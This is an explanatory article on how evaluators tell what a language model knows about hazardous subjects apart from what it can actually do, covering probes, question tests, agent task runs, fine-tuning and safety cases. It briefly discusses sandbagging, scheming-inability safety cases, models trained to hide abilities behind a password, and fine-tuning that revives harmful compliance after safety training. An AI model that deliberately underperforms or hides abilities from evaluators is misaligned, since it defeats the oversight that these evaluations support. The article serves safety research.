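# Hazardous Knowledge and Dangerous Capability in Language Models: What Internal Tests and Fine-Tuning Can Show

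## What a model knows and what it can do

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. That body includes textbooks, research papers and computer code, so a model can learn facts about pathogens or software weaknesses that could help someone cause serious harm. Hazardous knowledge is the set of such facts that a model holds. Executable capability is a separate property, the ability of a model to finish a whole task to a stated standard with stated tools and a stated budget. Risk assessors test for both, and the two sets of results do not always agree.

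A model that knows more about a routine laboratory technique can be worse at carrying it out. Suppose one model can answer every exam question about joining short pieces of DNA into a longer one, including which enzymes take part, at what temperature, and why the reaction sometimes fails. But when it controls a laboratory robot, it miscalculates a volume, does not notice, and never produces the joined DNA. Another model would fail the exam, but it opens the manufacturer's manual, copies out the volumes, runs the robot, reads the error messages and corrects its program until the experiment works.

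A real experiment resembles the case of the manual-reading model. In *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for AI systems, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a commercial DNA-assembly kit, photographs of the robot's deck and the starting concentrations of the DNA. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the robot's program. Its most frequent mistakes were small errors in the robot's programming language, such as the wrong label for one brand of plate. A human assistant passed back the error message, and the model corrected the mistake on the next try. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs. The model probably already knew the technique, which is standard and widely published, but the manual and the error messages supplied details that the work needed.

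Search made a clearer difference in a test that Meta ran on a coding model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes questions that usually require one particular scientific paper to answer, and models scored much higher once they could search a library containing those papers.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder case of the exam-passing model. Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download, came first of 13 models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens. It answered 61% correctly, while the median expert scores below 31% on questions from their own field. But Beam came eleventh on a task that required designing DNA fragments with software tools. These ranks exaggerate the contrast, because the top five models on the questions were within one percentage point of each other, and Beam still passed 82%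 of its completed design attempts and solved each of the ten designs at least once in three tries. Reflection AI also writes that results from a companion question test in molecular biology do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow.

### Why safety arguments depend on the difference

The simplest reason a developer can give for thinking a model safe to release is that it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning a claim that the system is incapable of some harmful act even with every safeguard removed. An inability argument is one way of building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear energy and aviation used safety cases long before AI companies considered them. Goemans, Buhl and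 colleagues judged that developers in 2024 relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly.

The template shows where such an argument can fail. It begins with a broad claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer breaks this claim into scenarios, such as a technically able non-expert using the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. For each scenario, the developer chooses proxy tasks to stand in for the real skill and reports how the model did on them. Each step from a real skill to a test result replaces one claim with another, which is sound only if the test represents the skill well enough. Goemans and colleagues base the argument on task performance, mainly in capture-the-flag exercises, where the contestant has to get past a system's defences to find hidden information. A developer who used a knowledge test instead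 would need the much stronger assumption that a model without the facts could not do the task.

Developers currently report a mixture of evidence about what models know and what they can do. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. The evidence in the card includes a multiple-choice virology test, on which the model scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221, and two long virology tasks, on which it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. These results bear on a lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. Anthropic conservatively treats its recent models as having reached that threshold and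 applies safeguards. For the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, it relies on weaknesses other than missing factual knowledge: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Google DeepMind has made a similar argument about a different danger. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company holds that such harm would require a model to match the best humans at stealth and to understand its own situation well, and it cites proxy tasks as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks this combination.

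Other safety evidence concerns knowledge alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material related to biological threats from its models' training text. When tested on completing statements without being given answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. This is good evidence about what the models had stored, but it does not by itself show that they could not help with a long biological task.

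SecureBio, a non-profit that writes many of the biology tests now in use, defends this premise in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. The essay argues that if a model clearly lacks certain knowledge even after testers have drawn out its best performance, we should be more confident that it poses no corresponding risk. It also stresses that wrongly declaring a model safe is far worse than raising a false alarm.

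### Basic terms

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Beam has about 501 billion weights. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. The network is made of layers (Beam has 52), and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer revises the hidden state using the surrounding text, and from the final layer the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The weights stay the same between conversations, but hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text. A fact can therefore enter a hidden state either from the weights or from text the model is given, such as a manual.

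A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. Say the property is whether a sentence about DNA assembly is true. The researchers run several hundred true and false sentences through the model, record the hidden state of each sentence's last token at one chosen layer, and fit a rule to most of the collection. In a common form of probe, the rule multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned coefficient, adds up the products together with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

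p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of coefficients. The researchers then test the rule on sentences they had held back. If the rule sorts them well, the hidden states contain information that separates true sentences from false ones. This result does not settle whether the model uses that information, and the answer depends on what it means for a model to represent a fact. Probes are one kind of concept-level internal test, a term that covers any method of looking for a named concept or fact in a model's internal states.

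Models acquire their weights in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text (23.8 trillion tokens for Beam). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It may use demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate, or rewards, which strengthen whatever behaviour earned them. Fine-tuning may involve only a few thousand examples, or it may be very large. In the reward stage of Beam's training, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks.

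Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model or remove it afterwards. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data, names data filtering and unlearning as the methods in use. Filtering removes documents before training. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, typically by making the model worse on text about that subject while preserving its performance elsewhere. Both methods target stored facts rather than the general skill of working through a long task with a manual open, which a developer would seldom want to remove.

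An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Software called the scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses what to do next. The scaffold may also give the model a memory and repeated attempts. On the DNA-design task, for example, Beam could use a programming language, a command line and a library of biology functions, and each attempt could last at most 800 messages or two and a half hours. The score might well have been different with other tools or a longer limit, so a claim about executable capability means little without those details.

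Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, a better scaffold or fine-tuning. SecureBio treats test scores as typically lower bounds on what a model can do, because a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of it than a standard test does. Formatting errors can lower scores. Several models in Reflection AI's comparison copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template into their replies, and the marking program would have counted correct choices as missing if the company had not first removed it. Refusals also lower scores, so Anthropic took some of its results from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to decline harmful requests. o4-mini-high succeeded more often with the physical robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its own work in the simulated task,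 whereas at the bench a person kept returning error messages until the program ran. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, possibly to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Four kinds of evidence

*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, distinguishes between tests of knowledge, tests of applied capability, refusal tests, and uplift studies. Refusal tests measure whether a model is willing to comply with a request, and uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they had before. Neither isolates what the model itself knows or can do. Four kinds of evidence matter most for comparing a model's knowledge with its capability.

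| Kind of evidence | What testers do | What they observe directly |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | Put questions to the model and mark its replies | Whether the model gives the right answer in that format |
| Internal tests | Run chosen text through the model and examine its hidden states | Whether a probe or another method finds a named fact or concept there |
| Task runs by an agent | Give the model a goal, tools and a budget, then check the outcome | Whether the model finishes the task with that scaffold, and how often |
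| Task runs after fine-tuning | Train the model further, then set it the same tasks | Whether the altered model finishes them, and how much training that took |

Question tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but their results depend heavily on the test's format. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised set of biology research tests, replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and had models work from files or search for what they needed. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older version, depending on the model. There is also a gap between written answers and physical work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, distinguishes writing a feasible laboratory protocol from producing anything with it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) warns that strong scores on knowledge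 tests may overstate a model's effect in the laboratory.

Internal tests can find information that does not appear in a model's answers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studies models that are trained on biological data and are not chatbots. Developers had filtered hazardous material out of these models' training data, but according to the paper, an adversary might still recover harmful abilities through probing and fine-tuning. However, a probe finds a property of a model's hidden states and does not show the model completing a task.

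Fine-tuning does not by itself turn a knowledge test into a capability test either. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as the company could make it, then tested it on four sets of biology questions. On average, the altered model did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. These scores give some indication of the answers a determined user could get out of gpt-oss, but only a test with a long task can directly measure whether that user could get the model to finish one.

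A long task requires a model to put steps in order, keep track of what it has done and recover when something goes wrong. A probe of the kind described above reads one property from one layer at one token. Can a test for concepts inside a model provide any evidence about its ability to carry out such a task? In fine-tuning, researchers change the model's weights and observe what it then does. If it succeeds, it may have had the ability already or gained it from the training. What does fine-tuning show about that ability that a test for concepts misses?

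## What it means for a model to represent a hazardous fact

People who say that a model "knows" a hazardous fact may mean any of four things: that a researcher can decode the fact from the model's hidden states, that the model can state it when asked, that the model uses it in its own computation, or that the model recognises it as dangerous. Each claim needs its own test, since one can be true of a model when another is false.

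A fact can be decodable even if the model hardly ever states it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses". Yet a probe on the model's hidden states ranked "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer.

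A model can also answer one question with a fact but fail to use the same fact to answer another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

A model can use a hazardous fact without recognising that it is dangerous. LatchBio, a biology software company, has a refusal test that mixes disguised harmful tasks with routine research. A model that completes a disguised task has used its knowledge of biology, but it may not have recognised the task's harmful purpose. It may also have recognised the purpose and completed the task anyway, and readers cannot tell from the refusal rate which happened.

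The claims are ordered only for convenience, and one can be true of a model without another. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to give hints that point to one secret word but never to say it, so they use the word without stating it. A model can also recognise a request as dangerous and refuse it without having any of the facts needed to fulfil it.

### How a probe reads a hidden state

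Probes test the first claim, that a fact can be decoded. The probe introduced earlier is called a linear probe because it uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned the coefficients w = (0.8, 0.5) and the constant b = −0.1. The sum is then 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, which the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−1), turns into a probability p of about 0.73 that the sentence is true. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Training chooses w and b to give true sentences a high p and false ones a low p, by minimising a penalty of −log p for each true sentence and −log(1 − p) for each false one.

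Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio set out the probing method in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, first posted in 2016. They fitted a separate probe at each layer to see where in a network a property becomes easy to read.

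The probe is only a weighted sum because a more powerful probe could compute the property itself. Suppose a model reads "47 × 86", and one of its layers holds both numbers but not yet the product. A large neural network trained on that layer might learn to multiply, and it would then output a product that the model had not computed. A weighted sum can compute much less, so its success is better evidence that the layer already held the property in a simple form.

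### Checks on a probe

Even a linear probe can learn things that the model never encoded. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can do well only by memorising each word's label, which also works on the held-back sentences because the same words recur there. Hewitt and Liang subtract the control score from the real one. If a probe has 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on the arbitrary ones, the difference of five points is very little evidence that the model encodes the real labels.

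A probe may also be picking up the wording of the prompt rather than the model's knowledge. If the prompt contains the word "pathogen", the model's hidden states will differ from those for a prompt about gardening, whatever the model knows about pathogens. Researchers can check for this with a text-only baseline, which is a classifier given the words but not the hidden states, or by repeating the probe test with the telltale words removed. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* used the second method on probes for sandbagging, flattery and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions in the prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

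Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict, from a model's hidden states at the last token of a question, whether the model would answer correctly. As a more demanding baseline, they trained probes to make the same prediction from the hidden states of a different model reading the same question. On the full sets of questions, these probes usually did about as well, partly because the three models compared were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions. When the researchers scored the probes only on questions where the models differed, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. A probe for factual knowledge therefore picks up something particular to the model, probably whether it has retrieved the fact from its own weights. But without this comparison, a developer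 could easily mistake a probe that detects the difficulty of virology questions for one that detects what the model has stored.

Neither check establishes that the model uses what the probe finds. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy made this point in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), where probes recovered properties that the models did not need for the task they had learned. In the same year Yanai Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing the property and watching what the model did. In the simplest version, researchers subtract from each hidden state the part that lies along the probe's direction:

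h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

After this step w·h′ is zero, so the probe returns the same probability for every sentence. If the step changes the model's behaviour more than removing a random direction does, the model was relying on that part of its hidden state. If the behaviour doesn't change, either the model was not using the property or it also encodes it elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not predict how much removing that property affected the model's behaviour.

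Researchers also run the reverse experiment, adding a multiple of w to the hidden state and checking whether behaviour changes. A change is weaker evidence here, because adding a large enough multiple may alter a model's output even if the model does not ordinarily use that direction.

It is also hard to use truth probes to tell whether a model has the right hazardous facts or merely plausible ones. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states carry information about whether a model's answer is true, but that a probe trained on one skill does not generalize to others. Servedio et al. (2025) object that such findings often rest on artificial sentences unlike anything a model would write. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model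 is recalling something. Some false answers draw on what the model knows about the subject, and their hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. If that is right, a probe could indicate confident recall of a laboratory technique that the model has wrong.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

The Volvo example comes from the most careful attempt so far to measure the gap between what can be decoded and what a model says. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as a matter of ranking. For each question they collect correct and incorrect answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and score each answer by some method. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

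K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

The Volvo example has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. K is 3/8 when the score is the model's probability of producing the answer, and 5/8 when it is the model's probability of calling the answer true after being shown it. With the probe, K is 8/8. On this definition, the model has hidden knowledge when a score that uses its hidden states gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

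The study covered about 1,700 questions on four subjects (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors) and three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The probe beat every output-based score in all twelve combinations of model and subject, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of a model's sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

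The probe cannot have learned these facts itself, because the researchers trained it on other questions. But someone must give it the right answer as a candidate, which makes the finding closer to recognition than to recall. A user who did not already know a hazardous fact could not extract it from a model this way. Ranking first is also a modest standard, since the probe gave "Volvo Buses" the top rank with a score of only 0.465, less than an even chance of being correct. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among answers the models had produced, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

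Later work suggests that models can state many facts they at first leave out if they are given a different prompt or more time. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with their written reasoning switched on and off, using simple questions that need no reasoning. Switching it on raised the share of questions that a model got right at least once in up to 100 tries, in some cases nearly doubling it. Part of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The extra tokens seem to let the model do more computation. The rest of the benefit came largely from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning, which made the answer easier to retrieve. If those facts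 were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too.

Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete the original passage with the answer cut off. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they did not know without it. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a single correct completion counts as encoding a fact, but a model must answer all four questions to count as knowing it. But models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones only when they had to produce the answer, not when they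 could pick it from a list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may often bring out knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) sums up this research by describing text generation as a lossy channel for what the hidden states contain. None of these experiments used hazardous facts, and developers treat such facts differently in training, so the percentages may not carry over. But it is probably still true that a model can fail a short-answer question about a pathogen and hold the fact anyway. Testers who want to rule that out should at least let the model reason and ask the question in more than one way.

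### WMDP and the limits of stated knowledge

The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is entirely multiple choice. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, though later papers count 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Specialists started from accounts of how an attack might develop, then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know at each stage. In biology, the stages run from the first idea through designing, building and testing an agent, and in cybersecurity, from reconnaissance to what an intruder does once inside. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

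Li and colleagues called the test a proxy because it leaves out the most dangerous information. A public list of such facts would itself help attackers. The questions instead cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. They hoped that a method which made a model forget the neighbouring facts would also remove the dangerous ones, and they used linear probes as one check that the knowledge had gone. (What unlearned models can still do is a separate matter, taken up later.)

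They also said that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon would require. The multiple-choice format is another reason for caution, because Calderon and colleagues found models recognising answers that they could not produce.

WMDP is now of little use for telling strong models apart. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.0% on the biology questions, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity, in tests run without the safeguards applied for users. The previous version, Grok 4.5, had already scored 90.9%, 87.3% and 83.2%. On two hands-on cybersecurity tests, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% and 39.8%, so its 90.1% on the questions would have poorly predicted at least one of those results. xAI still places the model below its own safety thresholds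 for dual-use knowledge, which it takes to mean that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained.

### DANGERLENS: hazardous words behind a refusal

When a model refuses to answer a test question, there is no answer to score. In *DANGERLENS* (October 2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues therefore asked whether two models that refuse equally often can differ in the hazardous concepts researchers can read from their hidden states.

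They built such pairs from Qwen1.5, Alibaba's family of small open-weight models, in versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. They gave one member of each pair only safety training, on 1,000 prompts with safe answers. They first trained the other on harmful answers to the same prompts, then gave it the same safety training. The team repeated the whole procedure three times at each size. Afterwards both members refused almost every request on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with average compliance below half a percent for every group.

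Yang and colleagues read the hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into words. For each layer, they estimated a matrix J that describes how a small change to the hidden state there affects the one at the final layer, averaged over 1,000 pieces of ordinary text. Multiplying a hidden state by J gives an approximate final-layer hidden state, and the model's usual output step then assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary. The researchers kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Unlike the probe described above, the lens needs no examples labelled true or false, and it can reveal words that nobody thought to look for.

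They applied it to 800 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eight categories such as cyber abuse, privacy abuse and physical harm. Biology has no category of its own. For each prompt, they took word lists from four points in the model's answer, at layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network. Another language model judged whether each word was a concrete harmful concept relevant to the prompt, without being told which Qwen model the word came from. It then sorted the words by role, separating harmful goals and the means of reaching them from words that only name a hazard or are part of a refusal. Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms.

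The models with a harmful past had more such words in their lists, but the difference was small. It was largest in the 4-billion-weight model, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. At each of the other two sizes, it averaged roughly 0.07 across the eight categories. For cyber abuse, the models with a harmful past had more such words at the two smaller sizes but fewer at the largest.

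Yang and colleagues tested the instrument using one training run at each model size. Refitting J on different texts made almost no difference. At 4 billion weights, using one shared J for both members of a pair raised the contrast from 0.121 to 0.302, while leaving J out lowered it to 0.052. The direction of the result at this size therefore seems fairly reliable, but its magnitude depends heavily on how the hidden states are read. At 0.5 billion weights, the contrast vanished without J.

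These tests change only the lens, and none of them removes a concept from the hidden states to find out whether the model was using it. The researchers also took their lists while each model was reading its own refusal, so slight differences in wording might explain part of the difference between the models. Having both models read the same refusal would settle this.

The researchers then trained both members of each pair on harmful examples and measured how quickly they began to comply. After 200 examples at 4 billion weights, the model with earlier harmful training complied with 44.8% of HarmBench requests and the other with 32.9%. After subtracting each model's starting rate, the gap was 12 points. By 800 examples it had disappeared. At 7 billion weights, the gap stayed between 3 and 6 points throughout, although the three runs often differed from one another by more than that. The earlier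 training had evidently left an effect that the refusals concealed. It is less clear whether the word lists measure the same effect. An appendix describes a regression to test whether compliance returned faster in categories with more hazardous words, but it reports no estimate.

While the 4-billion-parameter model was refusing one request, the word "phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 lists that the lens produced. Neither the request nor the refusal contained the word. After training on 200 harmful examples, the same model answered the request and used the word "phishing". Yang and colleagues chose this case after checking that the word appeared in the later answer, so it illustrates the method but does not test it.

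They classed "phishing" as a means of doing harm. But a model that recognises and declines a fraudulent request would have just as much reason to represent the word, and we cannot tell the two cases apart from the list alone. The list is even weaker evidence of skill. Phishing succeeds when a real person believes the message, and the experiment did not measure that. The HarmBench classifier records whether a model complied, so an answer that would fool nobody can count as a successful attack. A model that had only read news reports about phishing could produce the same word in the same lists as one that could deceive an experienced bank clerk.

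## What it means to be able to carry out a long task

Whether a model could deceive that bank clerk depends partly on how a user asks and what they give it to work with, so people who say a model "can" do something may be making claims of very different strength.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained to hide an ability behind a password, but its definitions of capability apply to any model. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses a capability if it would respond that well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not in effect supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot contain a French–English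 dictionary.

A broader claim is that the model could do the task after a stated amount of further training, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts. A model that translates badly under every reasonable prompt might still do well after training on a few hundred word pairs, or with access to the dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately exclude this broader sense. They define what a model possesses as what someone could exploit through a company's online service. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune them, so the broader claim matters more for an open-weight model such as Beam.

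It is not always clear whether a prompt supplies a capability or only part of it. Greenblatt and colleagues call their account informal, and reasonable people could disagree about the case in which o4-mini-high had the DNA kit's instructions in its prompt. Recording what the prompt contained is probably more useful than classifying the case.

A claim about what a model can do with certain tools and a certain number of attempts describes a system, because the result depends on more than the model's weights. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finishing a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give it a 1 − 0.9^20 = 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help only a user who can tell which one worked, which is easier with a computer program than with a laboratory protocol. The result also depends on the scaffold and any people involved. In the DNA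 experiment, the system that succeeded included a human assistant who passed back error messages.

A safety case that argues a model lacks a capability has to rule out everything that a realistic attacker could add. A single test can show that a model does not exhibit the capability, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that the model does not possess it, since there might be a better prompt that nobody has found. Fine-tuning is a more thorough way to search, but they note that it does not reveal what a model would gain from tools, a scaffold or a very large training run.

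### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers disagree about whether a skill is a kind of factual knowledge. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is so. A person can memorise the rules of chess and many maxims about good play and still play badly. Ryle also argued that learning more facts would not supply the missing skill. If acting intelligently always required consulting a fact first, then consulting that fact, which can itself be done well or badly, would require consulting another, and so on without end. He concluded that a skill is a disposition to act well in many circumstances.

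Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that the regress never starts. Someone who opens a door uses the knowledge that turning the handle will open it, without first consulting that knowledge. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that some particular way of riding is a way for oneself to ride. The learner has to grasp that way of riding practically, as something to do, so hearing this from an instructor while watching a cyclist is not enough.

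None of these philosophers was writing about language models, but their views suggest different answers about what a search for facts inside a model could find. If Ryle is right, a developer could list every sentence about DNA assembly stored in a model and still not know whether the model could assemble DNA. The developer would have to watch it try under varied conditions. If Stanley and Williamson are right, there is in principle a fact to find, but the fact is "this is a way for me to do it", and the model would have to store it in a way that guides action. A probe trained on true and false textbook sentences would probably miss it.

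Stanley and Williamson also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it. In one of their examples, a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play but cannot. A model that knows how to write and run a program but has no command line is in much the same position. On either view, failing to find textbook facts in a model does not rule out the skill. The two sides disagree about whether a better search of the model's internals could ever find the skill.

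### What a task needs besides facts

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. In its example, an agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose. Execution is doing each of those steps.

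In a real booking, the agent also has to keep track of which flights it has ruled out and get the airline's search form to accept its input. If it enters 3 April as 4 March, it needs to detect that the results are for the wrong month. If it has already paid, it has to cancel the ticket before buying another. It also has to finish comparing fares before the offer expires or it reaches its message limit. The scaffold can handle some of this work, for instance by letting the agent keep its list of rejected flights in a file.

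### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of finishing is then p^n. A model with a 95% chance of success per step completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and raising the per-step chance to 99% raises the completion rate to 82%.

Sinha and colleagues turn this formula around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to a chosen level s:

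H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s set to one half, a model that gets 95% of steps right has a less than even chance of having made no mistakes by step 14. For a model that gets 99% right, this happens at step 69, and for one that gets 99.9% right, at step 693. The 99.9% model could therefore complete tasks ten times as long as the 99% model, but a test of 200 separate steps could hardly distinguish them, since the 99% model would make about two mistakes and the other probably none.

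This formula treats any mistake as fatal. Suppose instead that the model notices a share c of its errors and retries the step once, and that the retry succeeds with probability r. The chance of getting through a step becomes:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × r

If p is 95%, c is 80% and the retry is as reliable as the first try, then p′ is 98.8%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. Noticing most errors therefore helps almost as much here as reducing the error rate from 5% to 1%. But a retry helps less if the model repeats its misunderstanding. If only half of retries succeed, the chance of finishing falls to 54%. If the error came from a false belief and nothing in the task corrects it, retries may not help at all.

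When steps are not independent, the chance of completing a task can be higher or lower than p^n. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of all tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, because its mistakes cluster in the hard ones. Steps also differ in difficulty. If every route to the goal passes through one step that the model gets right 10% of the time, its overall chance in one run cannot exceed 10%, however reliable it is on the other steps. A missing fact can have this effect if the model has no way to look it up. One mistake can also make the next more likely, which lowers the chance of success below p^n.

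### Execution with the facts supplied

To find out how much of this difficulty remains when a model has all the information it needs, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or stored facts. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

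The models tested came from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, had 4 to 32 billion weights, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model that got every step right with the same probability, about 95.5%, would do as well, so Qwen3's near-perfect start was a poor guide to its later reliability.

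Larger models lasted for more turns, even though the task required no facts from training. Ability on long tasks can evidently grow with size for reasons other than the capacity to store more facts, which is a common explanation for the advantage of large models.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, at a rate they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models they tested, which had more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect. Inserting more errors lowered accuracy, even in these models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully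 solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

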